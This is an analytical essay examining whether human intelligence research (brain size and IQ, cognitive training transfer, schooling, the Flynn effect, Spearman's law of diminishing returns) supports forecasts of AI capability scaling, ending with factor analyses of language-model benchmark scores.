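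Nave and colleagues avoided this problem by committing to an analysis in advance. They used scans of 13,608 British adults over 40 and controlled for sex, age, height, socioeconomic status and genetic ancestry. The correlation between brain size and test score was 0.19. This probably understates the relationship between brain size and intelligence, because the test had 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and a noisy test lowers the measured correlation. An earlier review found an average correlation of 0.39 in studies with excellent IQ tests and 0.21 in studies with only fair ones. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, a study of volunteers from the same project who had taken a fuller set of tests, mentions doubts about whether the short test alone is a valid measure of fluid reasoning.

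The findings also vary between groups. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* reports a significant correlation among women in every group studied but not among men in two of the groups, while Nave and colleagues found effects of similar size in both sexes.

Even an exact correlation between brain size and IQ would not show how much a bigger brain would change someone's IQ. A comfortable childhood might promote both brain growth and good test scores. Comparing siblings removes much of this influence, since they share parents and a home. The largest of the older studies comparing siblings used the head circumference of nearly 29,000 children aged 4 and 7. The correlation between head circumference and IQ was only 57% as large within families as between them. Even the within-family correlation may overstate the effect of brain size,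 because some children mature faster than their siblings and are temporarily ahead in both head size and test scores.

More recent sibling data from large samples and genetic evidence from 2019 both suggest that brain size has some effect of its own. Gene variants associated with larger skull volume also tend to be associated with more years of schooling, but many variants associated with schooling have no link to skull volume. One would expect this pattern if bigger brains lead to more schooling, rather than a third factor causing both. The genetic correlation was 0.41, so most of the genetic influence on schooling must work through something other than brain size.

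### From a correlation to points per 10%

To convert a correlation into IQ points, one also needs to know how much brain size varies. Researchers in *the evolution of human intelligence* (2006) calculated from 19 brain-scanning studies that genetic differences alone give brain size a standard deviation of about 7.8% of the average. With other sources of variation included, 9% is a reasonable round figure. Someone whose brain is 10% bigger than average is then 10/9, or 1.11, standard deviations above average in brain size. An IQ standard deviation is 15 points, so

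IQ points per 10% = correlation × 1.11 × 15 ≈ 16.7 × correlation

The table applies this to several correlations and works out how many OOMs of training compute would buy 120 points.

| Correlation | Basis | Points per 10% | Points per tenfold | Gap, lifetime learning | Gap, model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Studies with excellent IQ tests | 6.5 | 157 | 0.8 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs |
| 0.29 | Pooled studies, 2005 | 4.8 | 117 | 1.0 OOMs | 2.1 OOMs |
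| 0.24 | Pooled studies, 2015 | 4.0 | 97 | 1.2 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs |
| 0.19 | British sample, short test | 3.2 | 77 | 1.6 OOMs | 3.1 OOMs |
| 0.12 | The two rows above, cut to about 57% | 2.0 | 48 | 2.5 OOMs | 5.0 OOMs |

Davidson's estimate of 5 IQ points per 10% increase in brain size matches the older pooled studies. If a 10% increase adds only 2 points, a tenfold increase adds 48, and adding 120 takes two and a half tenfold increases. The gap is then 2.5 orders of magnitude on the lifetime-learning comparison and 5 on the model-size comparison.

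Two points is a pessimistic estimate because it combines a weak test with a large allowance for family background. Applying the same allowance to the studies with the best tests gives a correlation of about 0.22, or 3.7 points per 10%, and a gap of 1.3 to 2.7 OOMs. Davidson's input was therefore somewhat high but not unreasonable, and better brain studies would change his compute estimate by perhaps a factor of three in either direction. The larger uncertainty is in steps 2 and 3, which assume that IQ points are equal units.

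### Why IQ points do not extrapolate

Test makers fit IQ scores to a bell curve, so a score shows only a person's rank. The step from 100 to 115 is therefore not necessarily the same gain in ability as the step from 130 to 145. A different curve would have kept everyone's rank but changed the distances between their scores.

This hardly matters between 90 and 110, but 120 points is eight standard deviations, the distance from an IQ of 40 to one of 160. On the bell curve, only about one person in 30,000 scores below 40, and about as many score above 160. A tenfold bigger brain would take an average person to 220, a score that should occur about once in 1.6 quadrillion people, so no sample could show what someone with that score can do.

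The brain measurements cover a narrow range too. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* mentions a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. The largest was 43% bigger than the smallest, which is fewer than four successive 10% increases, whereas Davidson's calculation needs 24.

Brain sizes in that sample vary so little that very different rules fit the data equally well. Davidson's rule adds 5 points every time the brain grows by 10% of its current size. A rival rule could add 5 points for every extra 10% of the *average* brain. Between the smallest and largest brains in the sample, Davidson's rule predicts a difference of about 19 points and the rival about 18, and real scores are too noisy to tell these apart. But for a tenfold bigger brain, Davidson's rule gives 120 points and the rival gives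 450. Under the rival rule, 120 points would require a brain only 3.4 times as big, so the gap would be about 0.5 OOMs on the lifetime-learning comparison. Under a third rule, where each successive 10% increase adds fewer points than the last, the gap could be enormous. Davidson himself calls going from 10% to tenfold "extrapolating heroically".

Scales of AI capability have the same weakness. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's attempt to summarise a model's benchmark scores in one number, uses much the same mathematics as modern IQ tests. Epoch first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later 150, after changing only the scale's zero point and the size of its unit. That change is harmless, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But the relative distances between models depend on the curve Epoch assumes between capability and benchmark scores, and other curves fit about as well.

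The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person, which seems more concrete. Yet if every extra minute were an equal gain in capability, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. Over the same period, the index rises steadily while METR's task lengths rise sharply. Both scales put models in roughly the right order, but we can't tell from either how far apart the models are.

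The effective FLOP gap does not have this problem, since a FLOP is a real unit and the gap depends only on how much effective compute each task requires. The problem arises when we use IQ to link brain size to tasks. Justifying that link would require knowing what share of paid cognitive work people can do at each IQ, and what a brain several times larger than any human one could do.

### From the average person to Einstein

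Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument without using IQ points. He thinks forecasters picture a mouse, a chimp, an average person and Einstein evenly spaced along a line, and so expect AI to take about the same time to cross each gap. He places the mouse and the chimp far apart, but the average person and Einstein at almost the same point, because their brains are so similar in structure and number of neurons. An AI that reached the mouse's level in 2020 and the chimp's in 2030 might pass the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

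Alexander writes in the Slate Star Codex essay that he found this very convincing at first. As of September 2015, no Go program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later one beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Then he read research by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. She found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs had also improved gradually before 2015.

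The compute gap depends on the number of doublings, not the number of years. If the computing power available to chess programmers doubled every two years, it doubled 25 times in fifty years, an increase of about 7.5 OOMs. For Go, the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that AlphaGo needed 4 to 9 doublings of training compute, or 1 to 3 OOMs, to go from the level of an intermediate amateur to that of the best player in the world. The comparison is rough because the chess figure is for computation during play and the Go figure is for computation during training, but crossing the human range probably took very different increases in compute in these two similar board games. One reader of Alexander's essay attributed the difference to the methods, since the old chess programs searched through huge numbers of possible moves, whereas AlphaGo had learned which moves were worth considering.

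Davidson's reviewer objected to drawing conclusions about the whole economy from a single game. Only the very best Go players can make a living at it, so most of the human range of Go skill has no economic value. The comparison also leaves out the differences between Go and everything else people do.

Grace replies to Yudkowsky's picture with an argument from genetics. Harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people differ in how many they carry. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this does not imply that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Two brains can therefore be nearly identical and still perform very differently, and their similarity gives little information about how hard either would be to build.

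Alexander thought this left a puzzle, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the difference between that person and Einstein. But how close Einstein looks to the average person depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, as the IQ extrapolation does. For example, the encephalization quotient, a rough measure, compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger than the step from chimp to human as a ratio (five times versus three) but smaller as a difference (2 versus 5).

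The explanation Alexander found most promising, which reverses Yudkowsky's picture, is that humans may be so far beyond other animals that the range among people is also huge. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimp 20, the least able person 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI making steady progress would then spend most of its time inside the human range. Alexander also saw a less comforting implication. If evolution produced such a large difference so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

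Brain size explains little of what separates Einstein from other people. Its correlation with IQ is 0.19 to 0.39, so it accounts for only 4 to 15% of the differences in IQ. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* contrasts the large differences among people with the relationship across species, where a noticeable gain in ability takes a great many extra neurons. Most of what makes one person more capable than another is therefore more like a better algorithm than a bigger computer. Effective compute includes better algorithms, but no one knows how many FLOP would match Einstein's advantage.

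### How the estimate fits with the other evidence

Human comparisons also leave out the uneven abilities of machines. Davidson points out that someone with an IQ of 45 cannot multiply seven-digit numbers mentally, but a calculator can multiply them. An AI that is weak overall may still be excellent at a few things, so it can do 20% of cognitive work long before it has anything like the general ability of a person who could do the same share. This lowers the compute needed to reach 20% but not the compute needed for full automation, which widens the gap between them. Davidson therefore raised his brain-based estimate of the gap to 2 or 3 OOMs before combining it with his other evidence, which he gave weights from 1 to 5.

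| Evidence | Davidson's reading of the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute needed for AI that does all cognitive tasks | At most about 12 OOMs | 5 |
| Limits of the AI systems of the time | At most about 9 OOMs | 3 |
| Length of thinking required per training example | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences in compute between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
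| Brain size across animals | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ across people | About 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The fifth row relies mainly on Davidson's guess that two more jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would cross the gap. For the fourth row he also compared two systems of similar size. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, took roughly 20,000 times as much compute to train as the early language model GPT-1, a difference of about 4 OOMs. The estimate from animals is a compromise between starting from chimps and starting from rats. Human brains are about three times as big as chimp brains, which suggests a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs. Starting from rats gives 4 to 6 OOMs, on the generous assumption that rats bred for the purpose could do a fifth of cognitive work.

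Davidson reached 4 OOMs by judgement and gave no formula, but a weighted average of the five rows with definite estimates (counting "more than 5" as 5) comes to about 4.2. The difficulty of partial automation then pushes the figure down a little. Without the two rows on brain size, the average would be 5. Even if the recalculation with 2 points per 10% raised the human row to 5 OOMs, the average would rise only to 4.7. Davidson also adjusted the figure according to how much total compute he thought full automation would need, to 2 or 3 OOMs if it needed relatively little and to 5 or 6 if it needed a very large amount.

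The reviewer thought Davidson should take the largest of his lower bounds instead of averaging them, since the human evidence gives only a lower bound. If one friend says a journey takes at least an hour and another, who has also checked the traffic, says at least four, we should conclude that it takes at least four hours, not two and a half. Some of the lower bounds might even add together. If language tasks alone span 4 OOMs and tasks like StarCraft need another 4, the easiest and hardest tasks could be 8 OOMs apart.

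This objection matters most for wide gaps. Davidson wrote that a gap much above 5 OOMs seemed to him "in tension with" how IQ scales with brain size in humans and chimps. A lower bound of 1 or 2 OOMs cannot create that tension, because gaps of 3 and 8 OOMs both satisfy it.

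## Whether raising one ability in people raises the others

The correlations behind g come from comparing different people at one time, whereas the forecast is that abilities will rise together as AI systems improve. The closest human evidence comes from cases where abilities change through practice, extra schooling or brain damage, or from one generation to the next.

### Training working memory

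Working memory is the obvious ability to train, because some tests of it correlate with IQ at up to 0.80. In a typical exercise, called *n*-back, a person watches a stream of letters and signals whenever one matches the letter two or three places earlier. Psychologists distinguish *near transfer*, which is improvement on similar tasks (such as 3-back after practising 2-back), from *far transfer*, which is improvement on loosely related ones, such as an IQ test. If memory and reasoning depend on the same capacity, and practice improves it, far transfer should follow.

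*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Every study tested people before and after training and had a control group. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* gives the approximate effects as 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or near copies of them, 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and an average of less than 0.1 on verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic. On the IQ scale, 0.1 standard deviations is 1.5 points.

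The review did find a small gain in nonverbal ability among adults, of 0.10 overall and 0.15 for *n*-back. *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, which reports a randomised trial of its own, gives reasons to doubt these figures. The five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and a single test of nonverbal ability. Chance alone makes the averages of two groups of 20 differ by 0.3 standard deviations or more about a third of the time. In four of the five studies, the control group's scores also fell by more than the trained group's scores rose, a decline that has no good explanation.

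Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled 14 meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. The programmes included working-memory training, video games, music lessons and chess. Far transfer averaged 0.12, with averages for individual programmes ranging from 0.04 to 0.19. The overall average fell to 0.00 when they corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results) and kept only studies with active control groups, whose members did another engaging activity and so had similar reasons to expect improvement. Near transfer remained after controlling for such expectations. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, had noticed in their work on chess, music and memory training that effects were smaller in better-designed studies.

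Some specialists still disagree. *Are training and transfer effects of working memory updating training* cites a review by Au and colleagues that concluded far transfer does occur. Others object to pooling results from different kinds of training, since each may have its own effects. Gobet and Sala tested that objection and found that the programmes' effects differed by no more than chance would produce. The evidence is more limited for people whose abilities are declining. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* covers trials in people with mild cognitive impairment and estimates lasting transfer at close to zero, but only four or five trials followed people for long enough, and none had a low risk of bias.

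A defender of causal g can accept these results and argue that the training never changed g. The results are also compatible with mutualism, because in the 16-ability simulation, raising one ability raises each of the others by only a sixth as much, which here would be about 0.05. The trials do undermine the assumption that when two abilities are strongly correlated, raising one is an effective way to raise the other.

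### An extra year of school

School trains many abilities at once, for thousands of hours. The effect of schooling is hard to measure because children who do well on tests also tend to stay at school longer. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled three kinds of study that try to get round this, with 142 effect sizes from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people. The first kind compared people who had the same earlier test score but different amounts of education. The second used changes in the school-leaving age. The third compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling.

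Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points per year of education. The gains lasted throughout life and appeared in every broad category of ability they examined. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* divides the estimate into 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. It disputes the higher education figure because a single early test measures ability imperfectly. Among people with the same early score, those who continue to university may already be more able, and allowing for this made the estimated effect smaller.

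The other designs are stronger. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and different areas made the change at different times for reasons that had little to do with their pupils. Among more than 100,000 men who took an army IQ test at 19, each extra year of schooling raised scores by about 3.7 points. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* instead used gene variants associated with longer schooling and estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, per year. It also found that intelligence affects schooling.

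If schooling works by raising g, it should raise each test score in proportion to the test's g loading. If it raised g by 3 points, for example, a test with a loading of 0.8 should rise by 2.4 points and a test with a loading of 0.5 by 1.5 points. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, looked for this pattern in 1,091 people from in and around Edinburgh. Most of them had taken an intelligence test at school in 1947, at about age 11, and all took a battery of ten tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models, all adjusting for the score at 11. In the first, schooling affects the ten tests only through g. In the second, it affects g and also a few tests directly. In the third, it affects individual tests directly and does not affect g.

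The third model fitted best. Schooling had direct links to seven of the ten tests. The strongest link was with memory for stories, where one standard deviation of schooling (a little over a year in this group) was associated with a gain of about 2 points on an IQ scale. The three tests without a link all involved holding items in mind, such as repeating digits backwards. So an extra year of schooling did little for the ability that memory trainers had hoped to improve as a way of raising others.

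The margin between the models was small. All three were almost equally good by the usual measures of absolute fit, and the third did best on a comparison that rewards accuracy and penalises extra links. It also did best when the researchers varied the analysis, though once only marginally. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one test from childhood, and that a general gain might have existed at age 20 and faded by 70.

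The word "specific" can also mislead here, since the seven tests included pattern puzzles, word pairs, speeded copying of symbols and memory for stories. Schooling seems to have raised a wide range of abilities without raising whatever they have in common, perhaps because lessons exercise many different skills.

### A century of rising scores

Test makers keep resetting the IQ scale so that the average stays at 100. When people take both an old and a new version of a test, they tend to score higher on the old one, because the earlier population that set its average did worse. The researcher James Flynn documented this rise in performance in the 1980s, and psychologists call it the Flynn effect.

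*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost 4 million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores on whole test batteries rose by 0.28 IQ points a year, or nearly 30 points over the period. Scores rose fastest on tests of fluid reasoning, at 0.41 points a year, followed by spatial tests at 0.30 and tests of crystallised ability, meaning knowledge such as vocabulary, at 0.21.

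The abilities also rose at different rates. Crystallised scores almost stopped rising after 1987, gaining only 0.04 points a year, while fluid scores still gained 0.22. More recently, fluid scores have fallen in some places. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a decline among German students and notes that other researchers have found a slowdown in the United States and a reversal in Denmark.

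Pietschnig and Voracek concluded that the IQ gains were not gains in g, because scores rose least on the tests that reflect g most strongly. This conclusion depends on how they ranked the tests. Citing Johnson and colleagues, they treated crystallised tests as the closest to g and fluid tests as the furthest from it. That order fits many individual tests, but among broad abilities, fluid reasoning is the closest to g. Under that ranking, the same figures would show that the gains did follow g.

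A newer study, *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by estimating the g loading of each test in its own data. It analysed 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took one or more of three successive versions of the Wechsler test for children at ages 7 to 15, between 1957 and 1999. The general factor rose by about 3.1 points a decade, but eight of the 11 subtests did not rise by the amount their loadings implied. Coding, a speeded task of matching symbols, gained 3.25 points a decade more than expected, and vocabulary gained 3.25 less. In general, the visual and practical subtests gained more than their loadings implied, and the verbal ones gained less.

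The model with a single general factor fitted the Louisville data poorly by the usual standards, which makes the exact figures less reliable but also suggests that one number cannot describe the rise well. Most earlier studies of this kind found that gains on particular tests are not proportional to those tests' g loadings, so some psychologists call the gains "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reply that nobody calls the losses from fetal alcohol syndrome and iodine deficiency hollow, although those losses do not follow g either.

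Something in the environment raised nearly every kind of score at once over the century, so broad improvement does happen in people. But fluid ability, which rose fastest, gained about twice as much per year as crystallised ability, which rose slowest. After the mid-1980s, fluid gains halved and crystallised gains almost stopped.

### Weaker correlations among high scorers

Spearman suspected that g matters less among people of high ability. According to this idea, which psychologists call *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, mental tests correlate less strongly among them than among people of low ability. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test and then analysed seven other tests. The first component explained 43.6%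 of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers, which implies average correlations between the seven tests of about 0.34 and 0.26. Dividing the children by their spatial or numerical scores gave differences of similar size.

Spearman's law of diminishing returns, if it holds, would count against step 4 of the analogy, in which abilities converge as the general level rises. According to the law, abler people have more uneven abilities, so a high score on one test is a poorer guide to their other scores. If the same were true of machines, the strongest systems would have the most pronounced weak spots.

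The law could also widen the effective FLOP gap more directly. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* explains that researchers now test for the law by checking whether the line relating g to a test score bends downwards. Suppose a score equals 0.7g − 0.05g², with both in standard deviations. Raising g from 0 to 1 then adds 0.65 to the score, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.45. If effective compute followed a similar curve, each further order of magnitude would add less to performance, and the hardest tasks would take longer to reach than early progress suggested.

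A meta-analysis by Blum and Holling (2017), *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, covered 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years and found that correlations and g loadings fall as ability rises. But *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* reports that only a little more than half of those studies directly confirmed the law, and that critics faulted the review for omitting recent studies with newer methods. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested about 800 to 4,000 British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component explained more variance in the lower-scoring half at every age, but the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

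The pattern can also arise without any change in how abilities are organised. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated people whose scores were lowered to varying degrees by illness, low motivation or trouble understanding the language. A child with a fever does badly on every test, so these children end up in the low-scoring group and strengthen its correlations. The simulation produced the same difference between low and high scorers that researchers take as evidence for the law.

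Even a firmly established law would be modest evidence about machines, because it concerns correlations, and very able people with uneven abilities might still be good enough at everything to hold any job. The downward bend is more relevant, but nobody knows whether compute would follow the same curve.

### Abilities that fail or stand out alone

Damage to one part of the brain can impair a single ability, which was one of the objections to Thomson's theory, but it can also impair several at once. *Cognition Disconnected* studied 473 patients with damage to particular areas. The researchers estimated each patient's language, memory, spatial ability and processing speed, and mapped which damage went with which loss. The maps for the four abilities overlapped. Removing g, the variance the abilities shared, made the maps significantly more distinct, and in many cases an ability's separate location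 became visible only then. So patients lose general ability as well as specific abilities.

In savants, by contrast, one ability stands far above the rest. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* defines savant syndrome as an outstanding ability in someone with cognitive impairments, usually in music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics or mechanical and spatial skills. Savants usually also have an excellent memory, but only within their area of expertise. A few people have acquired such skills after a brain injury or disease. About half of savants are autistic.

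Savant skills are less independent of general ability than the famous cases suggest, though they look like the best human evidence that abilities can be independent. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* found that 62.6% of 254 autistic people had at least one special skill, most often memory, according to interview reports. Those with a special skill had an average Wechsler IQ of about 90, against about 80 for those without. *From High Intellectual Potential to Asperger Syndrome* cites a study of 125 autistic people in which 28.5% had exceptional skills but nobody with a nonverbal IQ below 50 did. People apparently need some general ability to have an isolated talent, unlike calculators and Go programs.

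### Practice compared with a larger learning system

A defender of the forecast can object that most of this evidence concerns the wrong kind of change. Practising *n*-back adds a narrow skill to a brain that has finished most of its development. Scaling an AI model means training a new one from scratch, with more capacity overall and usually more data on almost every subject. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* similarly describes human fluid intelligence as a broad and stable property of the nervous system, and says it is unsurprising that 10 or 12 hours of practice on one task fail to change it.

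Some rough arithmetic supports the objection. A 25-year-old has been awake for about 140,000 hours, so 12 hours of training add less than a hundredth of one per cent. A school year is roughly 1,000 hours of lessons and raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. If gains were proportional to hours, 12 hours would raise IQ by less than a tenth of a point, far below what any of the training trials could detect. The trials rule out a shortcut, but they could not have shown whether a large, general increase in learning improves every ability.

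The objection applies less well when AI developers train a finished model on a particular kind of work, such as programming, because this resembles practice more than growth. The human evidence is a reason to expect gains from such training to stay near the trained tasks unless someone demonstrates otherwise. Schooling is a closer parallel when developers broaden the training itself, and the study of Edinburgh pensioners suggests that wide teaching can produce wide gains without any change in a general capacity. If that parallel holds, models would improve less on tasks that the training doesn't cover.

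No experiment has enlarged a person's whole learning system. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of brain size, which are correlational, and from the Flynn effect, in which conditions improved for entire populations during childhood, when brains and abilities develop. The Flynn gains were broad, but some abilities rose faster than others. If changes in people are too unlike scaling for failures of transfer to count against the forecast, then the positive manifold cannot count for much in favour of the forecast, because it also comes from people whose brains nobody has scaled up.

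## Whether AI benchmark scores show a general factor

Developers have scaled up language models many times and published each model's scores, so researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Several groups have done this since 2023, and all of them found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. In most of their samples, the general factor in AI scores was stronger than the human one, but the groups disagree about where the AI factor comes from.

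### The first factor analyses

The earliest of these studies was *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Burnell, Hao and colleagues. One of the colleagues was Andrew Conway, who helped to develop process overlap theory. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how it worked. The researchers took 29 models released between June 2021 and January 2023 and analysed their scores on about thirty tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The smallest model had 410 million parameters and the largest had 530 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and counting them is the usual way to measure a model's size.)

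Burnell and colleagues settled on three factors: text prediction, reasoning (including mathematics), and "comprehension", which covered a mixture of factual knowledge, common sense and understanding of passages. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning, 0.43 with text prediction and 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

Three factors do not rule out a general one, since human abilities also fall into clusters beneath g. The tasks in this study had an average correlation of 0.56. In a set of thirty tests with that average correlation, the first principal component would explain about 57% of the variance. The three-factor description also fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues attribute to the small number of models.

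Ilić and Gignac (2023) had a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In a 2023 preprint of the study, they claimed that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. For the published version, they used scores downloaded on 8 March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the figure fell to 66%.

The site listed 3,862 models, many of them nearly identical, because developers often take someone else's model, train it a little further and upload it under a new name. Counting these as separate test-takers would be like testing one person many times. Ilić and Gignac removed models that a clustering program grouped as near-duplicates, models that had since disappeared from the site, and models of the same size with similar names. This left 591 models. Two less strict samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave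 much the same results.

The study used twelve tests to represent four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73. However, the four abilities did not appear as separate factors. A statistical model that included all four produced impossible values, and the one that finally fitted had a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading together.

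Some of the difference between models and people comes from how the tests work. A language model does not get tired, so a test can have hundreds of questions, and the scores contain little measurement error. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their battery was also narrow, with no spatial tests. Its three composites for subject knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured nearly the same thing. In people, the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only about 0.55 to 0.60. The general factor in these models was probably still stronger than the human one, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

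Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence", partly because they lacked spatial tests. They also drew on Gignac's earlier work with Szodorai, which argued that a test measures intelligence only if the task is new to whoever takes it. A language model may have read a great deal about the subject of a benchmark, in which case its score would measure achievement, as a school exam does. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores measure achievement, but their published paper leaves the question open.

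In 2011, after IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new battery of tests for the machine. In the harder version, the programmers could not add any data or algorithms to suit the tests. None of the studies of benchmark scores comes close to this. If the general factor measures achievement, it is some evidence that models have learned a lot about many subjects and weaker evidence that they could do kinds of work that are new to them.

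### Model size and the general factor

Ilić and Gignac also checked whether bigger models had more general ability. Across 577 models, the correlation between the number of parameters and the general factor was 0.54. Scores climbed steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and then rose slowly up to 80 billion. They estimated that size accounted for about a quarter of the differences in general ability, so the rest must come from other things, such as the amount and quality of the training data.

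In his Oxford master's thesis, Kearns argues that model size has a much bigger role and that the general factor is largely a stand-in for it. He used 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles such as spotting sarcasm or keeping track of objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. This figure leaves out the variance specific to each task, so it is not directly comparable with the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found. Model size accounted for almost half of the differences between models on this factor.

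Kearns then built a statistical model with two changes. It let size influence abilities directly, and it assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly from the level of guessing, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. The dominant factor now split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He concluded that the single general factor had been an illusion produced by size.

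His own results cast doubt on that explanation. When he used the S-shaped curve but left out size, he got almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The general factor therefore broke up almost entirely because of the curve.

In a simpler and more informative calculation from the thesis, Kearns predicted each model's score on each task from the model's size, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and correlated the remainders. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the total variance fell from about 62% to about 49%. So size explains part of the general factor in AI scores, but what remains is still about as strong as g in people.

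If Kearns is right about size, that does little harm to the forecast, which needs a general factor that developers can increase, and they can increase size. The harder problem is that many tasks seem to become achievable at different sizes, as his three factors suggest. The first factor was already high in fairly small models and covered tasks like counting objects and reading simple formulas. The second rose later and covered tasks like detecting sarcasm and logical deduction. The third appeared mostly in the largest models and covered tasks with several steps, such as tracking shuffled objects. These factors may well reflect how difficult the tasks are rather than separate abilities.

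Kearns also tested how well his factors could predict scores. For each task, he fitted a formula to the 80% of models that did worst on it and used the formula to predict the scores of the other 20%. The average error was 3.56 on his scale when he used size alone, and 1.16 when he used the abilities he had estimated from the other 18 tasks. But for one of the multi-step tasks, which involves working out when in the day a person was free, the error was about five times the average. Forecasters most need predictions for this kind of task, because weaker models give little sign of how the strongest ones will do.

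### Thirty-nine benchmarks and a second component

The studies so far used mostly written questions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* starts from the 39 benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which include tests of operating a computer, playing video games, repairing software and understanding video. The researcher kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the five most similar models.

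The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive and fairly similar weight on it. That share is about the same as in people but smaller than in the other studies of AI scores, probably because these benchmarks are more varied. The method of filling in missing scores may have raised the share slightly by making each model look more like its nearest neighbours.

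Researchers often test whether a component is more than noise by comparing its size with that of components from a same-shaped table of random numbers. Epoch's first component was far larger than any from the random data. The second was only slightly larger, and the rest were about as large as chance would produce.

The second component gave positive weights to office tasks in a simulated company, operating a computer and building factories in the game *Factorio*. It gave negative weights to two visual benchmarks and the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The researcher first described it as being good at carrying out tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague recognized the pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from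 OpenAI.

### The deep and contingent readings

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the correlation between benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. All the scores still rise because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each ability.

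Suppose a company's new model scores 10 points higher than its last one on coding, law and biology. A single improvement may have raised all three scores, or the company may have improved each skill separately, perhaps by paying programmers, lawyers and biologists to write training examples. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, because steady work on unrelated skills also produces a strong general factor.

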